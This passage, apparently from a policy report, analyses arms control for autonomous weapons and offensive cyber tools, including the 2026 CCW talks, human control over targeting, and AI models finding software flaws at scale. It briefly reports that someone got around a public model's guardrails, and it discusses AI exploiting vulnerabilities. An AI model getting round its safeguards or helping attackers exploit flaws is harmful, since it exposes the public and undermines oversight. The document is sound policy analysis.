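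A weapon sent against one particular tank formation that officers had identified apparently would not count, just as a drone that has only target lock does not. A weapon sent to find any tank in an area would count, because the machine decides which tank to hit. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify, because its operators chose the petrol station and its computer chose what to hit there. Whether it counts depends on whether the station or the propane tanks were the target.

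### The conference in November

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states wanted to move on to negotiating a treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a message to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a treaty within one year. A proposal to finish negotiations by 2028 had wider support.

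*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what followed. It reports that the majority kept weakening its proposal in the hope that Russia and the United States would join.

| Time | What the conference would ask the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
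| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly spelling out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the words Guterres had used. Its chief delegate said Moscow's instructions did not allow negotiations of any kind. The conference ended on 21 November with the weakest of these versions. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

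In 2021 the CCW's members had already asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Five years later, the experts now have to produce a single instrument and advise on its legal form. That is some progress, though any party can still block the result in 2028.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately wasted time while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections", 2026). The United States still opposed a binding treaty. It noted that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that month. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

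The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the new mandate "watered-down", according to Yeni Şafak.

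### How the allies divided

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The vote in 2024 was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, Russia and Belarus voted against both resolutions, India and Mali against the first, and North Korea against the second. The United States opposed neither, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a similar text in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in that committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the Red Cross.

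Only 30 of the UN's 193 members withheld their support in 2026, so the majority must have included many American allies. Support was lower in Geneva a month later, where campaigners counted just over 95 states in favour of a treaty. The CCW has fewer members than the UN, which explains part of the difference. States also find it easier to vote for a resolution with no legal force than to accept a deadline for limiting their own weapons.

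American allies took at least three positions. Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand, a Five Eyes member, were among the seven states that wanted a treaty within a year. Many other European and NATO states, along with Ukraine, said they supported a new protocol or could accept one. But The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France was probably more flexible than that, since its delegate had told the September meeting that France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work with whatever others could agree to.

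South Korea explained its caution in September by saying that rules need "all major states" to be effective. Turkey went further and said on the record that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey exports large numbers of drones, but its delegate cited legal reasons and the need for consensus.

China said little, though it supported "continuous development of rules" in September and appeared on The Guardian's list of states that might accept a protocol. But it has defined the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. In a paper it gave the experts in 2022, it described such a weapon as impossible to stop once launched and able to learn and expand its own abilities, among other required features. Hardly any weapon now in use would qualify, so China could support a ban based on this definition while giving up almost nothing.

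### Rules without a treaty

The oldest American policy on these weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt from this approval, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every target.

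In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by the end of September. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them. The Washington Post noted that parts of the existing directive resemble provisions that American diplomats removed from the UN text. A government may be willing to follow a rule it can change by itself but not to accept the same rule from others. The diplomats may also have been anticipating a looser directive.

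In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which invited other states to adopt some of the same ideas. It covers all military AI. Governments that endorse it promise to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including most of America's close allies, but China and Russia have not.

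International summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced similar promises. China endorsed a joint statement at the first, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed "Pathways to Action", a text meant to put the earlier promises into practice, according to Hiebert. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

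The United States also stayed away from a UN meeting on military AI in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In September Trump told the General Assembly that his country totally rejected "globalist" control of AI. Three years earlier, Washington was trying to persuade allies to sign the US declaration. These voluntary norms had depended heavily on American support. The 35 signatories in A Coruña show that a smaller group of allies is willing, at least on paper, to continue without that support.

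### Would a treaty change anything?

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that there were no convincing arguments for further limits, and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States takes a milder position. It wants states to work out in detail how existing law applies and to exchange information about their own practices, which it says would also build confidence.

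This view has some merit. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, and it binds Russia, which a new treaty probably would not. The legality of the Zaporizhzhia attack, for example, does not depend on whether a pilot or a computer chose the propane tanks. A country that ignores the current rules may also ignore new ones.

But governments do not agree on what existing law requires. Turkey accepted the September text only after stating that its "must" clauses reflected each state's own obligations and were not settled law for everyone. Neither Turkey nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Austria warned that without further rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches". Applying the law also requires judgement. A commander weighing likely civilian deaths against a military gain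 needs to know roughly what the weapon will strike and when, and may not know either if the weapon makes those choices later.

The main campaigners and the Red Cross want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or that behave too unpredictably to control, and to restrict the rest. This two-tier approach is narrower than the phrase "killer robot ban" suggests. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) criticises a "ban or bust" debate that may hide points on which states already agree.

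A treaty that prohibited only weapons incapable of lawful use would mostly repeat existing law, though it could still help by giving armies one standard for reviews and training. A ban on targeting people would be a new limit, and states might find it easier to accept now than later. In August, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Zaporizhzhia drone killed people but was apparently aimed at an object.

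Such a ban would also leave allies many of the weapons they want for defence. Autonomous drones could still attack the ships of an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait, or armoured vehicles entering the Baltic states. The ban would limit allies more against infantry advancing on foot in small groups, as Russian soldiers often do in Ukraine. Frontline states would have to give up autonomous attacks on such soldiers while Russia kept that option. And the ban would do little to slow competition in drones that attack ships, vehicles or radar.

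Rules on reliability are different because an army can benefit from them whatever its rivals do. A drone that mistakes its own side's vehicles for the enemy's endangers its owner, so strict testing is valuable even without a treaty. The requirements on reliability and predictability that the United States helped to remove in September are therefore among the easiest for allies to adopt alone.

### What is meaningful human control?

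Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013. The September text refers to "control and human judgment", without "meaningful". Nearly every government, including Russia, accepts some version of the idea, but Russia says states should decide for themselves what form control takes.

People can control a weapon at several points. A commander decides whether to launch it, where it may go, for how long and against what kinds of target. An operator may then have to approve each strike, or may only be able to stop one. Italy told the September meeting that control could be direct or indirect, so an officer who sets the limits in advance might have enough control.

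Human approval of each strike can also become a formality. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Working around the clock, one officer checking 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the work would have about 14 minutes per target. Even 14 minutes could be too little if the officers saw only the machine's summary and had no independent way to check it.

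Limits on time and area are easier to define. The CCW experts' 2023 report listed such limits, along with limits on types of target, as ways to comply with the law. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour and watching a strip one kilometre wide can search 25 square kilometres in 15 minutes, or 600 in six hours. A commander can know much more about who is in the smaller area, and the situation has less time to change during the shorter search. A treaty could set different limits for a city and for open sea.

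Checking compliance with any of these rules is much harder. Two drones with identical hardware can fall under different rules because one has received a software update. An inspector who examined a drone's software could not be sure that the army wouldn't change it later that day. The agreed definition covers what a weapon is "capable of", so it includes drones that have an autonomous mode their operators have switched off. It does not settle whether drones that could acquire such a mode within minutes also count. If they all did, the definition would cover a very large share of modern drones.

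Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable agreement shows why faster inspection would not help much. In their formula, λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before anyone has an opportunity to catch it. If an update is enough to cheat, λ is close to 1. At exactly 1 the condition becomes:

S ≥ G − k

The detection rate, τ, no longer appears in the condition. With the earlier figures for the reward for keeping the agreement (S = 30) and the cost of cheating (k = 2), a ban holds only if the weapon is worth 32 or less to the cheat, however good the inspectors are. For a ban on a more valuable weapon to hold, that reward would have to rise or the advantage from autonomy would have to fall, for example because defences against drones improved. A cheat might also need months to train crews and test the software, which would lower λ again and give inspectors something to detect.

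France and the United States said in September that the group still had to decide how states should review weapons they had modified. That gap matters for weapons whose behaviour can change with an update. Records of who approved each strike would also help, but the experts removed traceability from the text. Allies could still keep tamper-resistant records and show them to one another after an accident. An enemy would find these records less convincing, because a government that controls the weapons can also choose which records to show.

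### With the great powers or without them

The first remaining option is to spend 2027 and 2028 negotiating a text that the great powers will accept. It would probably describe existing law in more detail, add some measures on testing and human judgement, and leave states to enforce them. South Africa and South Korea, which disagree about how urgently states should negotiate, both warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. A text that Russia, China and the United States all accepted could give their officers a common vocabulary for discussing accidents. It would also apply, at least politically, to the armies that use these weapons most.

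After what happened in 2026, this route looks unpromising. The majority gave up nearly everything it had asked for and got only a two-year delay in return. Meanwhile, armies will buy many more autonomous weapons and become more reluctant to give them up. A government that doesn't want a binding treaty in 2028 can repeat what Russia did in November.

The alternative is to negotiate outside the CCW, either in the General Assembly or at a separate conference like the one that produced the landmine ban. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. States used the General Assembly for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text at a UN conference in March 2013, supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained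 but joined in 2020. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly attract some major powers later. But most of its early members would be states that make few of these weapons and don't expect to need them soon. Russia would stay out, and so would the United States under its present policy. Finland and the Baltic states have just left the mine ban treaty, so they would be very unlikely to accept another ban that did not bind Russia. Japan and South Korea have also shown little interest in rules that do not include the major powers.

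Belgium and New Zealand would then have to decide how to fight alongside allies that had not joined. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions allows its members to take part in joint operations with states that still use them, and a new treaty could do the same. Such a clause would let the allies keep operating together but would weaken the ban. Without it, members might have to refuse to share targeting data or host American drones. Refusing would put more pressure on Washington but make those members less useful allies.

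States could work outside the CCW before 2028 and still take part in the Geneva talks. If enough governments showed they were ready to act without Russia and the United States, those two would have more reason to make concessions in the CCW. That threat is fairly weak while most of the allies that make advanced drones prefer a non-binding agreement. Even without Russia's consent, those allies could adopt common rules for their own forces on testing, human approval and time limits.

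## Can offensive cyber tools be limited?

Allies that adopt common rules for their drones can at least inspect one another's drones. Inspecting offensive cyber tools would be much harder, because even close allies hide them from each other.

### Why there is nothing to count

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and reportedly used it to gather intelligence for more than five years. When the NSA learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, which locked computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's health service. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, which destroyed data and cost companies more than $10 billion,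 a figure that Ngày Nay's *Liên hợp quốc* ("The United Nations") repeats.

EternalBlue illustrates most of the obstacles to arms control. Nobody outside the National Security Agency knew it existed, so no treaty could have counted it. Showing it to an inspector would have ruined it, because the inspector's government could have arranged a repair of the flaw it exploited. A missile is just as dangerous after an inspector has seen it. Coe and Vaynman argued that states refuse inspection when it reveals too much. Inspecting a cyber tool can also make it useless, even if the agreement would allow the state to keep it.

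A thief steals a cyber tool by copying it, which leaves the original in place. When the NSA's tools were stolen, the agency still had them, and they soon became widely available. Because tools can be copied this way, a government that promised to delete its own could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

The same cyber tool can be used for both spying and sabotage, as the EternalBlue exploit was. An intruder in a power company's network may be there for either purpose, and the company often can't tell which before the power goes out. Nearly every government spies, and international law does not clearly forbid it, so few governments would accept a ban on tools their intelligence agencies use every day.

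Finally, proving who is responsible for a cyberattack is hard. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers found within weeks that the clues were false. But the United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until October 2020, and a penalty that comes more than two years after an attack is a weak deterrent.

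For these reasons, governments have mostly tried to limit how states use cyber tools and who may buy them, and have hardly tried to limit which tools states own.

### Keeping a flaw secret or having it fixed

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret for its spies and soldiers to use, or it can tell the software's maker. It cannot protect only its own side, because its hospitals and ministries run the same software as its rivals do.

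In November 2017 the White House published the rules American agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Officials from the intelligence, defence, commerce and other departments compare the flaw's value for spying with the harm others could do with it. Britain published a similar process a year later. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the other 9% could include most of the valuable ones.

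Much depends on how soon someone else will find the flaw a tool exploits. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied other software the same year and put the figure at 15 to 20%. The table shows the chance that nobody else has found a flaw. Its last row is a guess at how AI might change that chance.

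| Chance of rediscovery per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

At the lowest rate of rediscovery, a government can tell itself that keeping a flaw secret does little harm at home, but at the highest, a rival or a criminal will probably have the flaw within a year or so. There are signs that rediscovery is speeding up. On Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI models, entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September 2026 to more than 1,600 two months later, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some of these may only repeat other entries on the list, so they do not give a rate of rediscovery.

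Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for fixing flaws, but it could also tempt a government to use a flaw quickly, before it expires.

Unlike most disarmament, disclosing a security flaw and getting it fixed also stops rivals from using it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this helps Chinese state hackers. If allies disclosed more of the flaws they found, those hackers would have fewer to use. But one ally's disclosure can also end another's spying operation, and neither may know beforehand.

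### What AI has changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

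The research group Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The model completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

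Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with heavy spending. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data. It was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

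Glasswing gave defenders only a short head start. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, was already two to three months ahead of the same trend. By June, Anthropic had released a model to the public, Claude Fable 5. Someone had apparently found a way around its guardrails, and the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models.

Software makers and researchers publish most known flaws in a shared catalogue, which gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) show how quickly the catalogue is growing.

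| Flaws recorded | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to November | 42,369 | 106,057 |
| November alone | 3,009 | 17,223 |
| Rated critical, November alone | 255 | 1,439 |

In June FIRST, an international association of incident responders, raised its forecast for the number of security flaws catalogued in 2026 to about 66,000, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported. The count passed that in September. Part of the rise comes from organisations adding old flaws to the catalogue, but VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of it to AI, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) ("Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025").

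Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries, especially in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November Anthropic had 37,966 findings in such software and had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes and called the result a "staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked that count against Anthropic's figures and found 629 repairs, about one in eight of the flaws reported. VulnCheck's count was lower because maintainers had fixed many flaws without replying to the report. Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck, as KIberblick points out, sells data on flaws, and Anthropic sells the model that finds them.

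Flaws can be fixed only as fast as people can do the work. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The reports also vary in quality. By early November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and confirming six minor flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

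Nearly 33,000 findings have not yet gone to anyone who could fix them. Many may be worthless, but outside experts judged 94% of those they checked to be genuine. Anthropic intends to disclose them, so it does not face quite the same choice as the NSA. Until then, however, they are worth stealing. When the project began, Nick Reese of New York University said, "Wow, that's a big target," according to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026).

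On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes' cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about frontier AI. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier AI will transform both attack and defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement urges company boards to install security patches faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace software that no longer gets updates, restrict who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach.

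This is sound advice, and it helps that five governments gave it together. But the statement doesn't commit the governments themselves to anything, such as disclosing more flaws or leaving certain kinds of targets alone, even though one of its signatories works for the agency that built EternalBlue.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

For now attackers seem to be gaining, because AI finds flaws in hours and people take weeks to fix them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Clubic reports that someone tried to exploit a flaw in a controller for supermarket refrigerators within an hour and 40 minutes of VulnCheck publishing it. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March. France has separately blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary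 Guards for sabotaging refrigerators in about 700 supermarkets, and found controllers of the same brand among the affected equipment.

Sceptics reply that attackers ignore nearly all the new flaws. In July a US government catalogue showed no rise in the number under attack, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). VulnCheck puts the share that attackers use at a steady 1.4%, but the total is growing fast, so a steady share still means more flaws under attack. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its own list of those under attack, or about 80 a month. By mid-November it had added 1,363, which means about 190 a month since the start of July. Some of the additions may be old cases that came to light late, but the reassuring figures from the summer look out of date.

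In the long run, defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. Google found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update. Ed Skoudis, who runs a security firm, told IT Brew that Glasswing was a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers get equally good models.

Fixing half of all software flaws would achieve very little. Suppose an attacker finds five flaws at random in a product. If the maker has already fixed half of the product's flaws, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five still works. If it has fixed 90%, the chance is 41%, and at 99% it falls to 5%. Defenders may therefore work for years with little benefit and then become much safer fairly quickly. New software keeps adding flaws to fix, especially programs that AI writes on demand and nobody checks.

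The balance between offence and defence will probably differ across devices and organisations. Browsers and phones that update themselves should get safer, while factories, small firms and supermarkets with old equipment may get more exposed. In Jervis's terms, states would have less to fear from one another if defence had the advantage. That is still a long way off, and a state that expects its tools to stop working in a few years may be keener to use them now.

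### The UN's norms

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, should not knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory, and should encourage people to report security flaws so that they can be fixed. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all its members to follow the norms. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

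Evidence that the norms have restrained anyone since is hard to find. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that state behaviour "has not meaningfully changed". It cites the compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos from which criminals have taken an estimated $75 billion through online fraud since 2020. Their locations are well known, but no government has applied the norm about territory to them. The norms may have prevented attacks that nobody knows about, and they give governments agreed terms for making accusations, but these benefits are hard to measure.

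The UN now has a permanent forum for the subject, the Global Mechanism. States agreed to create it on 11 July 2025, after four years of talks in a working group, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. It held its first full session in July 2026 and will review its work every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Its two specialist groups are due to start meeting on 7 December.

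As the forum started, states blocked 50 of the 92 outside expert organisations that applied to take part. Any state can block an organisation without giving a reason. Russia alone objected to 43, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. European states blocked some Russian organisations in return.

At the July session, Russia asked for legally binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted to keep the norms voluntary, as Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in action", 2026) reported. In the talks on autonomous weapons, however, Russia has refused to negotiate any binding rules. Its delegate in July named interference in states' internal affairs among the greatest dangers, and Western governments have long suspected that a treaty against such interference would help to justify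 censorship. They also doubt that anyone could verify it. The United States has been cautious about AI here too, and joined Israel in opposing detailed work on AI threats in the earlier working group, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*.

### The pledge on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, which is partly why both could accept it. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with such theft the year before, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions.

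The security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the number of networks they were breaking into had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also credited the American charges, the publicity around Chinese hacking, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought freelance hacking by officers under control. The remaining groups may also have become better at hiding.

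The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed. The next month the United States charged two men with stealing secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan also criticized China. Much of the hacking seemed to have moved from the army to this ministry and its contractors.

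China's restraint after its pledge is still the best evidence that a rival will hold back in cyberspace, at least for a while. The pledge covered one kind of conduct, private companies could see roughly whether China was keeping it, and China stood to lose something if it did not. After the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, partly because of technology theft, China had less to gain by keeping the pledge.

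### Controls on sales

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, added "intrusion software" to its control lists in December 2013. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls apply to systems that create or operate such software, and each member decides for itself which sales to license.

When the United States published a draft of its own rule in 2015, security companies objected that it would also restrict defenders, who constantly send details of flaws across borders so that others can fix them. The US government went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule did not take effect until 2022.

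Governments have enforced the controls against a few sellers. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2016, and German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher companies in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the controls have not stopped the trade, because governments often approve the sales. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, licensed exports of Pegasus, the NSO Group's phone spyware, to governments that used it against journalists and politicians.

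Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the market in commercial hacking tools. Israel, home to several leading sellers, did not join the founding declaration. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed a voluntary code, promising to supervise their own use of the tools, buy only from responsible sellers and control exports. No figures yet show that the process has reduced sales or abuse.

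Pressure from a large buyer has had clearer effects. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, and the credit-rating agency Moody's soon warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had abused. But a later government can relax such a policy. The Biden administration had suspended the US immigration agency's contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, and the agency revived it in 2025.

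All these measures assume that good tools come from a limited number of specialist companies. A government that can get working exploits from a general-purpose AI model has less need to buy them from NSO. Allies would then have to supervise AI developers, and neither Wassenaar's list nor the Pall Mall code was written with them in mind.

### Naming the culprit together

Allies increasingly accuse attackers jointly. A government acting alone has to ask the world to trust its secret evidence when it blames Russia or China. When several agencies reach the same conclusion, a denial is less convincing and the accused state finds it harder to single out one accuser for punishment. The Five Eyes and several other states blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. In July 2021 the United States, Britain and other allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign that breached tens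 of thousands of Microsoft email servers. The European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, because its members disagreed over how openly to confront Beijing.

The EU created a system of sanctions for cyberattacks in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. Every member state must approve each name. Few Russian intelligence officers keep money in Europe or take holidays there, so asset freezes and travel bans have little effect on them.

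Neither accusations nor sanctions have produced a lasting fall in attacks. In February 2024 the Five Eyes agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure operators, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. Public attribution is still useful, because it usually helps victims find and remove the intruders, who then have to build new tools. It also helped bring about the 2015 pledge, when China had reason to expect sanctions.

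### How allies attack together

NATO has no offensive cyber tools of its own. Since 2018 its members have been able to offer "sovereign cyber effects" to an alliance operation. A NATO commander asks for a result, such as disabling an enemy's air-defence radar on a certain night. A member that knows how to do this decides whether to help and, if it agrees, its own staff carry out the operation under national law. The other allies see the result but not the tool. The United States, Britain, Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands were among the first to volunteer.

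The arrangement protects secrets but makes planning difficult. A commander can't count on an effect that a member may refuse to provide, or judge the side effects of a tool that nobody will describe. One ally may also shut down a network that another is using to spy. A similar problem arose outside NATO in 2016, when US Cyber Command prepared to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers around the world. Some of the servers were in friendly countries, and American officials argued about whether to warn those countries.

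NATO's arrangement also sets no limits. Members have agreed how to share the results of attacks, and could use the same channel to agree which targets to leave alone. Britain has moved in that direction on its own. Its National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations, promised in 2023 to keep them "accountable, precise and calibrated". More allies will soon have such forces, and Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets its police and armed forces disable attackers' servers.

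### Can constant contact produce limits?

In 2018 the United States adopted a more active doctrine called persistent engagement. Until then it had mostly kept its cyber forces in reserve and hoped to deter serious attacks. Under the new doctrine, Cyber Command works against rivals every day, as close as possible to where their attacks begin. During the congressional elections that November it reportedly cut off the internet connection of a Russian "troll factory" in St Petersburg. It has also sent teams to more than 20 countries, at their governments' invitation, to look for intruders in their networks.

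Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who did much to develop the theory, argue that this activity can create limits without a treaty. Computer networks are so closely connected that rivals are always in contact, and a state that waits for a serious attack only lets its rivals accumulate small gains. When each side keeps pushing back, both learn what the other will tolerate. They call the result "agreed competition", in which states compete hard but stay below the level of an armed attack.

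The record partly supports them. States have carried out thousands of known cyber operations, and none has clearly led to a war. After President Trump called off the strike on Iran in June 2019, the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers, and Iran did not visibly escalate in response. The cyber operation may have let both governments respond without killing anyone.

Critics doubt that the doctrine caused this restraint, since states mostly avoided war over cyber operations before 2018 as well. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that rivals might respond to American pressure with more attacks of their own. In terms of Richardson's equations, Fischerkeller and Harknett expect contact to lower k, the strength of each side's reaction, while Healey fears that contact will raise k. A rival that finds Americans in its networks cannot tell whether they are there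 to defend or to attack, which is a severe form of the security dilemma. The Volt Typhoon hackers complicate both views, because they have stayed below the level of an armed attack, as the theory predicts, while preparing for one.

Healey and Jervis suggested in 2020 that cyber operations can ease tensions when relations are fairly calm but escalate an acute crisis. When leaders already expect war, they may see such operations as the start of an attack and strike before they lose the systems they need to fight. If Healey and Jervis are right, governments can infer little from the lack of escalation so far about what would happen during a confrontation over Taiwan.

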